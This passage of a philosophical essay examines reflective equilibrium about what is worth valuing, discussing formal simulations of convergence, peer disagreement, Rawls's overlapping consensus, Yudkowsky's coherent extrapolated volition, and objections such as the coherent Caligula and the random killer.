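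Exact agreement is a demanding test, so Freivogel also checked whether people's views were compatible. He used every pair in which both people reached at least one full equilibrium state, and compared each of one person's results with each of the other's. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. This rise overstates how far people moved towards each other, because Freivogel counts a pair as incompatible if either person's own commitments are inconsistent. Random commitments are often inconsistent, whereas a full equilibrium state is always consistent, so some pairs may have become compatible mainly because each person resolved their own contradictions.

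Reflection also made 17% of the initially compatible pairs incompatible. Freivogel explains that this happens when only a very unsystematic theory would account for both people's commitments, so each person adopts a simpler theory that conflicts with the other's. For example, one woman values friendship and gardening, and another values friendship and mathematics. Their values are compatible until the first decides that only caring for living things is worthwhile, and the second that only understanding is. The first now has to deny that mathematics is worth doing for its own sake, and the second has to deny that gardening is.

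Freivogel's last measure is similarity, which runs from 0 to 1. Each sentence adds a penalty of 2 if two people contradict each other on it and 1 if only one of them has a view. Dividing the total penalty by twice the number of sentences and subtracting the result from 1 gives the similarity. Suppose two composers ended in the two states that Clara could have reached, one putting people first and the other putting work first. They contradict each other on four of the seven sentences, and on two more only one of them has a view. The total penalty is 10 out of a possible 14, so their similarity is 0.29. The average similarity for Freivogel's pairs rose from 0.46 to 0.57.

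He repeated the simulations with other weights.

| Account / systematicity / faithfulness | Pairs with the same result | Compatible pairs, start to end | Average similarity, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 / 0.55 / 0.10 | 34% | 18% to 57% | 0.59 to 0.67 |
| 0.55 / 0.35 / 0.10 | 27% | 7% to 31% | 0.46 to 0.57 |
| 0.70 / 0.20 / 0.10 | 31% | 5% to 31% | 0.53 to 0.59 |
| 0.55 / 0.20 / 0.25 | 24% | 13% to 30% | 0.56 to 0.57 |
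| 0.46 / 0.10 / 0.44 | 15% | 13% to 23% | 0.54 to 0.55 |

(The starting figures vary because different pairs reach full equilibrium states under different weights.)

Freivogel attributes most of the agreement to systematicity. There are fewer simple theories than complicated ones, so people who insist on simplicity have fewer ways to disagree. Faithfulness seems to matter as well, since the two rows with equal systematicity show less agreement where faithfulness is higher. However, in the model, a high weight on systematicity also led Ruth to drop two of the three things she valued, without giving her any reason against them. If two people agree about final ends because each has dropped whatever made her outlook complicated, their agreement is weak evidence that they were right to do so.

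### Does anything go?

To test the complaint, raised by De Maagt, that every starting point leads to its own result, Freivogel ran the model on 30 more sets of implications, using all 2,186 possible sets of starting commitments for each. In the typical case, 870 starting points reached a full equilibrium state. They led to only 22 different results, or about 40 starting points per result, so the complaint is wrong about the model.

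A weaker version of the complaint still holds. In all 30 sets, every sentence was accepted in at least one full equilibrium state and rejected in at least one other. If one of the sentences were "friendship is worth having for its own sake", some people would end up accepting it and others rejecting it, and each would have a theory that fitted her views perfectly. A single starting point almost never led to such conflicts over every sentence (8 of 30,879 runs). Freivogel concludes that the conflicts come from people's different starting positions, and that people who discovered them would have reason to reconsider. They probably would, but the people in the model can't discover anything about each other, so the simulations don't show whether reconsidering would help.

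The random sentences in Freivogel's simulations have no moral content. Nearly everyone dislikes pain, depends on others as a child and grows fond of particular people, so real people's starting judgments should overlap more than random ones, and the simulations probably make agreement look too hard. But they also make it look too easy in another way, because both people in a pair accept exactly the same implications and weigh simplicity in exactly the same way. Those implications can include whatever follows from background theories, so the pairs have in effect already settled the disputes that Daniels hoped to make tractable, and most pairs still disagreed.

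### One case at a time

Baumgaertner and Lassiter built a different model, in which people meet cases one by one and adjust a single rule as they go. Each case is a list of five yes-or-no features, so there are 32 possible cases. A rule consists of a central case and a tolerance, the number of features on which another case may differ from the centre and still be accepted. Excluding rules that accept everything or nothing leaves 32 possible centres and 4 tolerances, or 128 possible equilibria.

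We can apply this to ends by treating each case as a way of spending a year, described by five features: whether it is pleasant, useful to others, skilled, shared with friends, and lasting in its results. Suppose two sisters both start with the rule that a year is well spent if it has at least four of these features. They first consider a year of hard, unpleasant work with friends on a beautiful boat that nobody needs. The rule excludes this year because it is neither pleasant nor useful to others, but both sisters feel that it would be well spent.

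The model includes four kinds of agent (simulated person), which differ in what they usually do about such a conflict:

- A rule-changer moves the centre of the rule.
- A tolerance-changer allows more or fewer differences from the centre.
- A "peeler" gives up the intuition and keeps the rule.
- A postponer sets the case aside for later.

Suppose both sisters are rule-changers. One stops requiring a central example to be pleasant, and the other stops requiring it to be useful. Each new centre differs from the boat year in only one feature, so both sisters can now count that year as well spent. They then consider a pleasant year with friends that produces something lasting but takes no skill and is no use to anyone. Neither has an intuition about it, so each follows her rule. The first sister rejects it because it differs from her centre in three features, and the second accepts it because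 it differs from hers in one. They now disagree about 8 of the 32 possible years, though they had the same starting rule, intuitions and strategy, and neither made a mistake.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter ran the model with groups of ten agents who worked separately. They designed it so that every agent would reach an equilibrium, partly by never letting an agent reopen a case it had already decided. When the agents in a group began with different rules, they reached close to ten different equilibria on average. Ten agents choosing at random among the 128 equilibria would reach about 9.7, so reflection seems to have brought the agents in these groups very little closer together.

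Starting with the same rule increased agreement more than anything else. Even then, agents with more intuitions diverged more, because each intuition could conflict with the rule and force another choice. Tolerance-changers agreed more often than rule-changers, since there are fewer ways to change a tolerance than a centre. But some tolerance-changers, after a run of cases they felt they should reject, became so strict that they accepted nothing.

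The agents in the groups that came closest to full agreement shared a starting rule, a usual strategy, a ranking of features by importance, the proportion of cases they had intuitions about, and the order in which they considered the cases. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think it would be extremely surprising if actual people shared all five. They also tried making the intuitions more orderly, so that every case the agents felt they should accept had one feature in common. This helped the agents agree when they had few intuitions, but made no visible difference once they had intuitions about more than a tenth of the cases.

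Kelly and McGrath suggested that people who started with justified judgments might converge. In this model, agents can have the same rule, intuitions and order of cases and still reach different results. Smith could reply that someone can follow the method flawlessly without being fully rational. He could add that a fully rational person would have a reason to move the centre one way rather than the other, but he would then have to say what that reason is.

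### Why the two models differ

The people in Freivogel's simulations agree more than the agents in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's, though part of the difference comes from how the studies measure agreement. If four results were equally likely, two people would agree 25% of the time, close to Freivogel's figure, but a group of ten would finish with an average of 3.8 different results, still far fewer than ten.

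The rest of the difference comes from how the simulated people reason. In Freivogel's model, a person sees every sentence at once, compares all the possible theories, and can return to any judgment she has given up, so early accidents matter less. She also prefers simple theories, which people can reach from many starting points. The agents in the other model see one case at a time and make the smallest change that handles it. They have no preference among the 128 rules, and their past verdicts limit what they can do next, so early accidents have lasting effects.

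Baumgaertner and Lassiter warn against treating the models as rivals, since each represents a different part of what people do. Someone who writes down all her judgments and looks for a theory to fit them is more like a person in Freivogel's model. Most people reflect on their ends more like the agents in the other model, because they deal with a job offer one year and a dying parent another, and seldom reconsider earlier decisions. If so, we should expect less agreement about ends than Freivogel found, at least among people who never discuss them.

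### When people hear one another's verdicts

In a later study with seven agents, Baumgaertner and Lassiter let the agents communicate. Each agent announced its verdict on a case to its neighbours, which used it mainly to break ties. When an agent's rule implied rejecting a case but its intuition was to accept it, the agent gave up its intuition if a neighbour had rejected the case. If the neighbour had accepted the case, the agent changed its rule, provided that its earlier verdicts allowed the change. An agent with no intuition about a case also changed its rule, on the same condition, if a neighbour's verdict conflicted with that rule. The study compared four arrangements, in which each agent heard from no one, from the two agents beside it in a ring, from four others, or from all the others.

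Brun, Betz and Beisbart report that agents with more connections were more likely to settle on the same rule. A conference abstract for *Precedent and interpersonal convergence in the method of reflective equilibrium*, which appears to be an earlier version, adds that more connections encourage convergence but don't guarantee it.

In this study the agents' intuitions all pointed to one correct rule, which none of them knew at the start. Three cases were enough to identify it. Suppose the tolerance is fixed at one feature, and the agents should accept YYYYN and YYYNY but reject YYYNN. Only two rules accept the first two cases, one centred on YYYYY and the other on YYYNN, and the third case eliminates the second rule. When the experimenters gave out only copies of these three cases, the largest group to find the correct rule averaged 1.7 members out of seven. When they gave every agent the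 right intuition about all 32 cases, most agents found the rule, and communication made almost no difference. Communication helped most between these two extremes, when the agents as a group had more information than any one of them.

Communication also made the agents' shared rule depend partly on who happened to announce a verdict first. If Ruth asks five friends whether professional standing is worth having, and each has heard the previous one's answer, their agreement may be little better evidence than the first friend's opinion. She would learn more by asking each friend separately before they discuss it. But if her friends know different things, for instance because one has retired and another has been dismissed, discussion could help all of them.

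Some political philosophers deliberately include other people's judgments in the method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study of social disadvantage in which Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit presented their views to disadvantaged people and those who provide services to them, interviewed them, and revised their theory in response. Alice Baderin prefers to use the public's judgments about particular cases but not its theories, because many people have no general theory or hold conflicting principles. One advantage of using the public's judgments is that people who have never heard of a philosopher's theory can't have adjusted their judgments to fit it. But the philosopher still decides what to do with these judgments, so the method may improve her views without bringing anyone else to share them.

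### Finding where two people diverged

T. M. Scanlon suggests that people who reach different equilibria should trace how they came to differ. They may have started with different considered judgments, revised their judgments differently, or considered different principles. At each point where they diverged, each person should ask whether they still think their own decision was better or would now change it.

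Suppose Owen's friend Martin has also read Singer's argument about the drowning child, but gives nothing to distant strangers. Both men started out thinking they should save the child. Owen then found no difference that would justify ignoring the strangers, while Martin thought he had found one: he would be the only person at the pond, but millions of people could give to the strangers. Owen hadn't considered this, so he imagines ten other adults standing around the pond and doing nothing, and still thinks he should wade in. If Martin agrees, he has lost his reason for treating the cases differently and will have to find another or change his mind. If Martin thinks he could walk away because the others are there, the two men still disagree, but they have traced their disagreement about how to live to their judgments about this one case.

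Tracing a disagreement in this way works only if both people remember or have recorded how they reached their views. Freivogel similarly proposes that people should report an equilibrium together with the starting commitments, arguments and weights that produced it. Tracing a disagreement may not end it. Two people may find that their views diverged at a choice where each still prefers her own option, or that they chose differently for no reason, as the sisters with the boat did.

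Tersman recommends setting aside disputed judgments before reflection begins. According to Brun, Betz and Beisbart, he draws on a debate about how to respond to disagreement with an epistemic peer, someone about as well informed as you and as good at judging. He takes the conciliatory side, which holds that such disagreement should reduce your confidence. He concludes that a judgment your peers dispute is not a considered judgment, so you shouldn't start from it. If both sides drop their disputed judgments, they start with more in common and are less likely to reach radically different results.

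Tersman admits that this has a drawback, because people with fewer starting judgments are more likely to face ties. If Clara has no view about the painter, putting people first scores slightly higher than putting work first, but only because she thinks the composer should miss her premiere. If a friend whose judgment she respects disagrees with her about the composer, and she removes that judgment, the two results tie. She and her friend may then have the same starting judgments, but if each picks a result at random, they will disagree half the time.

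His critics also doubt that people can identify their moral peers when they disagree about so much. Tersman replies that we do agree on some moral principles, and that we can recognise a peer even when we disagree. With final ends, experience seems relevant too. Someone who has never spent a day alone outdoors is not Ruth's peer on whether time in wild places is worth having, but someone who found such time worthless after ten years as a forester might be. Almost any end is disputed by some thoughtful people, and if Ruth dropped every judgment that any of them rejected, she might have no ends left to think about. She would do better to lower her confidence in a disputed judgment than to drop it, though the formal model can't represent this.

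### Agreeing on less

Rawls came to think that free people will never all agree about how to live. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he starts from the observation that citizens of a free society hold different comprehensive doctrines (general outlooks such as a religion or utilitarianism). He hopes for an overlapping consensus, in which people with different doctrines accept the same political principles, each for their own reasons. A Catholic might support freedom of conscience because God wants people to come to faith freely, and a utilitarian because persecution causes misery. Rawls distinguishes this from a compromise, which people may abandon once they have the power to get more.

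In his earlier book, Rawls had asked only about the views of the reader and the author. Annette Baier objected to a similar restriction, saying she wasn't content with a theory that fitted her own judgments if other people would need different ones. The later Rawls wants a reflective equilibrium that is both wide and general, where "general" means that "the same conception is affirmed in everyone's considered judgments". (He calls this "full" reflective equilibrium, which is unrelated to the full equilibrium states of the formal model.) The shared conception covers only political justice, so Owen, Ruth and Clara could all accept it and still disagree about what makes a life good.

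Rawls didn't show that such a consensus was likely to form. Richard Lohse examined the question with a version of the formal model in which citizens change only one sentence at a time. His citizens start from judgments about particular matters and reflect separately, but they share a set of arguments that connects these judgments with four comprehensive doctrines. Some of the doctrines may also imply a political conception of justice. Brun, Betz and Beisbart report that consensus on the conception became more likely as more of the doctrines implied it, as Rawls suspected. This is to be expected, since a person in the model who adopts a theory has an incentive to accept whatever follows from it. Lohse's dissertation, *Pluralism, Consensus, and Justification*, extends this work and distinguishes global from local forms of overlapping consensus. But a simulation can't establish whether Catholicism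 or utilitarianism actually implies a particular set of political principles.

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, made a proposal that depends on convergence about much more than politics. He wanted an extremely powerful future machine to act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". The machine would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had developed further together. It would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed, though Yudkowsky wanted it to require less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. Requiring agreement protects people from having a controversial ideal forced on them, but the machine would do little if their wishes stayed far apart. Like any appeal to idealised wishes, the proposal also depends on how someone specifies the extrapolation, because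 people who had developed together for a thousand years might agree on something they would have rejected had they developed separately.

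## What reaching equilibrium justifies

Two people can reflect carefully and end up with values that contradict each other. So unless what is worth having varies from person to person, reaching equilibrium can't guarantee that someone's values are correct, though it may support a weaker claim. Suppose Ruth finishes her reflection and concludes that close friendship and time alone in wild places are worth having for their own sake, and that professional standing is not. She could claim that these views are coherent, that it is reasonable for her to hold them, or that they are correct.

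A view can be reasonable but mistaken, as when a juror convicts an innocent man on good evidence. A person can also hold a correct view for no good reason. Coherence is easier to establish than reasonableness or correctness, because Ruth can check her list for contradictions. But to decide whether to give up 15,000 a year for her friends and the hills, she needs her views to be at least reasonable.

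### Whether fit can create credibility

Richard Brandt argued in 1979 that coherence doesn't even make a person's values reasonable. He distinguished credence, which is how strongly someone believes a thing, from credibility, which is how much it deserves belief. When Ruth rated friendship at 9, she recorded her credence. Brandt complained, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that nobody had given a reason to think that people's initial credences in normative beliefs match the credibility of those beliefs. Beliefs based on observation have some credibility before anyone fits them together, but Brandt thought that a firm moral conviction has none. Knight quotes his question: "Is one coherent set of fictions supposed to be better than another?" Readers of a long fantasy series can reconcile every date in it without getting any closer to showing that the battles took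 place.

A calculation shows how far he is right. Suppose Ruth gives even odds to the principle that close relationships are worth having for their own sake, and five of her judgments about particular cases support it. Suppose also that she is 1.5 times as likely to make each judgment if the principle is true as if it is false, and that a mistake in one doesn't make mistakes in the others more likely. One judgment alone would raise the probability of the principle from 50% to 60%. All five together raise the odds to 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88%. Several weak judgments can therefore give strong support when they agree.

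But if Ruth would be just as likely to make each judgment whether or not the principle was true, the odds stay at 1 to 1, no matter how many judgments agree. And if her upbringing made her less likely to make them when the principle was true, with a ratio of 0.8 instead of 1.5, the five judgments together would lower the principle's probability to about 25%. Agreement multiplies whatever credibility the judgments already have, so it can't help if they have none. Defenders of the method conceded this long ago, and Beisbart and Brun point out that Goodman said so in 1952. It is still disputed whether people's judgments about value have any credibility.

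### The woman who thinks she must kill at random

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath made the objection more vivid in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010). They assumed there are moral truths that people do not create, and asked whether the method is a good way to find them. A woman might judge that she is morally required to occasionally kill people at random. If she is calm, well informed and confident, and gains nothing from the killings, her judgment meets Rawls's conditions. We can reconstruct the argument in four steps.

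1. Someone could hold this as a considered judgment.
2. She could follow the method without making a mistake and still hold it in equilibrium.
3. It would not be reasonable for her to believe it.
4. So following the method without a mistake is not enough to make a belief reasonable.

A defender could try to block the first step by requiring people to start only from judgments that are already reasonable. The method would then be seriously incomplete rather than too weak, because it doesn't explain what makes those judgments reasonable, and that is most of what needs explaining.

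The assumption about moral truth matters most at step 3. If the truth were simply whatever survived a person's own reflection, the woman's belief might be true for her, and it would be hard to call it unreasonable. But if the truth is independent of her, it is a mystery why holding a judgment calmly and finding principles to fit it should bring her closer to the truth. The argument also works for final ends if we replace the woman with a man who judges that other people's pain is worth having for its own sake.

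T. M. Scanlon's description of the method casts doubt on step 2. He says that a person has to learn more about her considered judgments while she looks for principles to account for them, and may modify them as a result. The woman would have to ask why anyone must die, and why she should pick the victims at random. She would probably find no principle that explained this and also fitted her other beliefs about people, so her judgment would be unlikely to survive, though a stubborn enough person might keep it. Scanlon also holds that we can accept that someone has searched conscientiously for an equilibrium and still deny that she is justified in accepting the result. He can therefore agree with the conclusion in step 4, but if the method isn't enough to justify the woman's judgment, Ruth can't claim that her own equilibrium is enough either.

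Catherine Elgin rejects step 2 on other grounds. She agrees with Brandt that coherence cannot create credibility, so she holds that an outlook is in reflective equilibrium only if it includes commitments that are credible apart from their fit with the rest. If none of the killer's commitments has this independent credibility, she hasn't reached an equilibrium, however well they agree. This answers the charge about coherent fictions, but it may not exclude the killer. Baumberger and Brun develop Elgin's account in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, and they require only that "enough" of the final commitments have independent credibility. The killer might meet that requirement with sensible views about promises and theft, and hold a theory that connects them with her duty to kill.

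Yuri Cath is willing to deny step 3. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary, he suggests that people who start from beliefs radically unlike ours may not be unreasonable when they reach equilibria that seem perverse to us. This is persuasive about someone who lacked the relevant facts, such as a doctor in 1750 who bled his patients, but less so about the killer, who knows what she is taking from her victims. Accepting it would also make the word "reasonable" less useful to Ruth, since she learns rather little from hearing that her view is reasonable if the killer's is too.

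Carl Knight disputes Brandt's starting point. He argues that a person's considered belief in a moral claim is weak evidence for it, because we can't be certain that moral truth is independent of belief. Almost any other evidence could outweigh it. Suppose Ruth gives a 4% chance to the theory that whatever a person believes about value after careful reflection is true, and that on every other theory her belief in a claim makes no difference, leaving it at 50%. The probability of the claim is then 0.04 × 1 + 0.96 × 0.5 = 0.52. Knight adds that even this much may decide the matter when there is no other evidence. He also thinks that clearing away distortions may bring people closer to the truth if moral realism is correct.

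However, the killer's belief gains from the 4% in the same way, so this argument gives no reason to treat her differently from Ruth. Knight replies separately that people like her resemble a scientist with a cast-iron commitment to creationism. His findings may be unreasonable even though he seems to follow scientific procedure, and nobody blames the procedure. Knight thus accepts that the killer is unreasonable but denies that this discredits the method. The comparison is limited, because the creationist has to explain away fossils that anyone can examine, while the killer has to explain away only judgments, and she may not share ours.

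Together, these replies make a good case that the method seldom protects a view as bad as hers. They don't show that equilibrium alone makes a view reasonable, and only Cath comes close to claiming this.

### Judgments that nobody can support further

The man in Hume's example hated pain and could give no reason for it. Any chain of reasons seems to end like this, go on forever, or come back to where it started. Foundationalists think that some beliefs can be justified without support from other beliefs, so a chain of reasons can end with one of these. Coherentists think that every justified belief needs support from other beliefs, but that beliefs can support each other in a loop or a web.

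Most writers have taken reflective equilibrium to be coherentist. On that reading, the man's judgment that pain is bad is justified if it fits the rest of his outlook. It might explain why he thinks cruelty is wrong and why he pities injured animals, and those judgments would support it. The philosopher David Brink adds that people also have beliefs about when their moral beliefs are reliable. They may believe, for example, that they judge worse when they stand to gain. Such a belief may support a judgment that nobody can defend directly.

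Coherentism, like the formal model, has trouble with a judgment that is connected to little else. If support comes only from how well judgments fit together, Ruth has less reason to keep her judgment about wild places than to keep another that she holds no more firmly but that happens to belong to a coherent group.

On the modest foundationalist reading, Ruth's judgment has some standing of its own because she holds it on reflection. The judgment is still open to revision, whereas older kinds of foundationalism relied on beliefs nobody could doubt. Knight supports the reading with a thought experiment about two complete packages of judgments, principles and background theories. Each is perfectly coherent, but they contradict each other, and nothing outside them favours either. If a woman believes the first after full reflection, then under the method she should accept it. Coherence can't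 be the reason, because the second package is equally coherent. The only difference is that she believes the judgments in the first. Knight concludes that the method combines modest foundationalism with coherentism, since coherence can also outweigh what someone was at first inclined to believe.

He seems right that coherence can't supply all of the justification. The modest reading also suits final ends better, because it lets a person value several unconnected things without treating the lack of connection as a fault. But she then has to say where a judgment's credibility comes from, and having always believed it is a poor answer. Baumberger and Brun therefore separate independent credibility from the credibility a judgment had at the start. Ruth's view of professional standing lost much of its credibility when she remembered the promotion vote. If she spends a month in the hills and comes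 to think that solitude is worth having even on miserable days, her new judgment may have independent credibility, though it wasn't on her first list.

### Coherent people with monstrous ends

How much an equilibrium can establish depends partly on what, if anything, makes moral judgments true. Brink, a moral realist, believes that moral facts hold whatever anyone thinks, and that reaching equilibrium gives a person evidence about them. On this view, Ruth may claim that her belief that friendship is worth having is reasonable, and probably correct if her judgments are reliable. She must also admit that she could be wrong even after perfect reflection.

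Rawls came to call his theory constructivist. He thought principles of justice are objective if they result from a procedure that suitably represents citizens as free and equal, and he claimed this objectivity only for "limited political purposes". Ruth's conclusions about friendship and wild places are not principles of justice, so his theory can't show that they are objective. It can only show that she may live by them, since they require no injustice to anyone.

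Sharon Street's constructivism covers every reason a person has. She holds that something is a reason for Ruth if the judgment that it is one withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of Ruth's other evaluative judgments, given the facts. Coherence then helps make something a reason, rather than only being evidence that it is one. If friendship is worth pursuing from a standpoint that is really Ruth's and is fully coherent, no further fact could show that she was wrong to pursue it. She can still be mistaken if she overlooks what her values imply or believes something false about her friends. And if Clara's judgments support putting people first and putting work first equally well, there seems to be no deeper truth about which she has more reason to do.

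Street tested this view on an example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, the ideally coherent Caligula. He is cruel like the Roman emperor, and his overriding aim is to make other people suffer. He has no false beliefs, makes no errors in reasoning, and has no values that conflict with this aim. We can add that he has read all of moral philosophy and was unmoved by it.

A realist can say, as most people want to, that Caligula is mistaken because suffering is not worth producing, no matter what he thinks. But he has done everything Ruth did, and done it better, so a realist who treats her equilibrium as evidence has to explain why his isn't evidence as well. The realist would have to say that her judgments respond to value and his don't. Caligula would say the reverse, and neither he nor the realist can prove their claim from premises the other accepts.

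Rawls can condemn what Caligula does without settling whether Caligula is mistaken about the good. In *A Theory of Justice*, interests that require injustice have no value, so Caligula's enjoyment of cruelty counts for nothing when citizens decide what to allow. It doesn't follow that cruelty is bad for Caligula. Rawls accepted that counting blades of grass could be good for a man whose nature made him enjoy nothing else. Apart from the limits that justice sets, nothing in his account of a person's good rules out worse pursuits.

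Street accepts that a truly coherent Caligula would have most reason to torture people. She tries to make this less shocking by asking readers to imagine in detail what he would have to be like. The historical Caligula presumably also wanted affection, safety and admiration, and torturing people is a bad way to get them. A being with none of these wants would be more like a visitor from another planet than a cruel human being. The rest of us would also have excellent reasons, from our own standpoints, to stop him.

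A character who seems consistent when described in a single sentence may turn out not to be when we fill in the details of his week. Derek Parfit described a man who cares about his pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses Street's distinction between two ways of understanding him. If the man's preferences change at midnight, so that on Tuesday he bitterly regrets having scheduled an agonising operation for that day, then his earlier and later selves are effectively in conflict.

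Street's answer removes most of the practical worry, since no actual person is likely to be an ideally coherent Caligula, but the theoretical problem remains. His victims might think that he has reason to stop, as well as that they have reason to stop him, and on Street's view the first belief would be false. Realists avoid this result, but they have to explain how anyone can learn through reflection facts that Caligula can miss while reasoning perfectly. People who find the result about Caligula intolerable have a reason to accept realism, but that reason doesn't prove realism true.

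Baumberger and Brun argue that a person who revises enough of her starting judgments has changed the subject. If a theory implied that it was right to hurt others for one's own enjoyment, they say, we would conclude that it wasn't a moral theory. That may stop Caligula from calling his outlook a morality, but he can reply that he was working out what to live for, and he hasn't changed that subject.

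### A version meant to survive every objection

Beisbart and Brun noticed that defenders of reflective equilibrium often answer each critic with a different version of it, rather than defending one version against all of them. They collected eight objections and looked for one version that could answer them all. Besides the charge of emptiness, the objections are that the method relies on dubious intuitions, preserves bad starting points, changes too little, rests on coherence alone, doesn't lead to the truth, has no unique result and demands too much of real people.

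In the conception they settle on, a person's outlook has to meet four conditions:

- Her commitments, her theory and her background theories agree with and support one another.
- The theory serves her epistemic goals, such as simplicity, precision and wide scope.
- The outlook respects the commitments she has put in along the way, though she may revise any of them.
- Some of the final commitments are credible independently of their coherence with the others.

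The last condition separates the method from coherentism. Beisbart and Brun call the result a weak foundationalism, because independent credibility is necessary but never sufficient for justification. They reply to Brandt that the condition applies only to the final outlook, so a person may start with commitments that deserve no credence and drop them later. They also assume that people normally have some success in judging which of their commitments are credible, and argue that anyone who isn't a sceptic about justification has to assume this. That assumption is easier to grant for memory or perception, where people can often discover their errors, than for final ends.

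They let a person's background theories settle which commitments have independent credibility, as they did with filters on the starting judgments. They compare their position with reliabilism, which holds that beliefs are justified if they come from reliable processes but likewise doesn't list those processes. The comparison is fair, but a reliabilist can usually test a process against known results, and there are no known results about what is worth wanting.

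To meet all the objections, Beisbart and Brun give up three things that many people hoped to get from the method. The first is a strong connection with truth. They hold that the method gives the kind of justification needed to understand a subject through a theory, which differs from the kind needed for knowledge, though they could have argued instead that it leads to the truth well enough. A theory can aid understanding while being somewhat inaccurate, and they allow a person to prefer a moral principle that is easier to apply over one that is more accurate. Owen's rule of giving a fifth of his income might qualify on these terms.

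They also drop the expectation of a single result. They consider it normal to get more than one when there are several standards that can conflict. Physicists, for instance, have rival solutions to the measurement problem in quantum mechanics, each better than the others by some standards and worse by others. They also treat equilibrium as an ideal that people can approach but perhaps not reach, so a person can claim only to be nearer to it than she was before.

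Beisbart and Brun remark that a defence which rejects too many of the critics' expectations would hardly be of interest. Their own defence is still of interest because it excludes unrevisable starting points and outlooks supported only by coherence. But it depends on their unproved assumption that coherence can raise modest credibility to the level that justification requires. Ruth's five judgments show that this can happen when a person's errors are independent. Judgments about ends often come from the same parents, friends and profession, so the errors in them probably aren't independent.

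Understanding is also an odd goal for someone in Ruth's position. She would like to understand her values, but she has to decide how to spend the next twenty years, and an illuminating but false theory could lead her to spend them badly. Baumberger and Brun hold that even understanding takes more than equilibrium. They think a person must also be able to use her theory, and the theory must meet some standard of rightness outside her own outlook.

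### What to ask of someone who claims an equilibrium

Suppose a senior partner at Ruth's firm tells her that after years of reflection he has reached equilibrium and concluded that professional achievement is the only thing worth having for its own sake. She should find out whether he means only that his views are consistent or also that she ought to share them. She can accept the first claim, but she needs to know a good deal more before accepting the second.

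She could begin with the commitments the partner gave up. On Elgin's account, he should be able to explain why each one once seemed as reasonable as it did. He used to think, for example, that his marriage mattered apart from his career. If he can say what misled him, he may have learned something, but if he says only that this belief didn't fit his theory, he has given a reason to doubt the theory.

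Ruth should also ask what supports his remaining judgments besides their agreement. He may offer five, each that a colleague's life seemed to go well because of what she achieved. If he formed each one by knowing the colleague over many years, together they might justify something like the 88% confidence in the earlier calculation. If he took all five from speeches at retirement dinners, they are closer to one judgment repeated five times, and justify about 60%. Rechnitzer and Schmidt would let him start from judgments like these, but he would have to examine where they came from before relying on them.

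Ruth can also ask which rival view he found hardest to answer, and whether he could have reached a different result that served his standards equally well. If he can't describe any view that tempted him, he has probably done little more than narrow reflection.

Ruth would have to ask how he reached his conclusions, because she can't tell from a finished list of values which entries have independent support. Beisbart and Brun leave open whether justification comes from the final state or from the process that led to it. She would have to ask even if only the final state matters, in which case a man who acquired exactly the same outlook under hypnosis would be just as justified.

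How much evidence Ruth should demand depends on whom a mistake would harm. A mistake by the partner would mainly harm him and, if he is still married, his wife. If he also concluded that his junior staff's exhaustion didn't matter, Ruth should want much better evidence, and she could start by asking whether he had ever discussed it with them.
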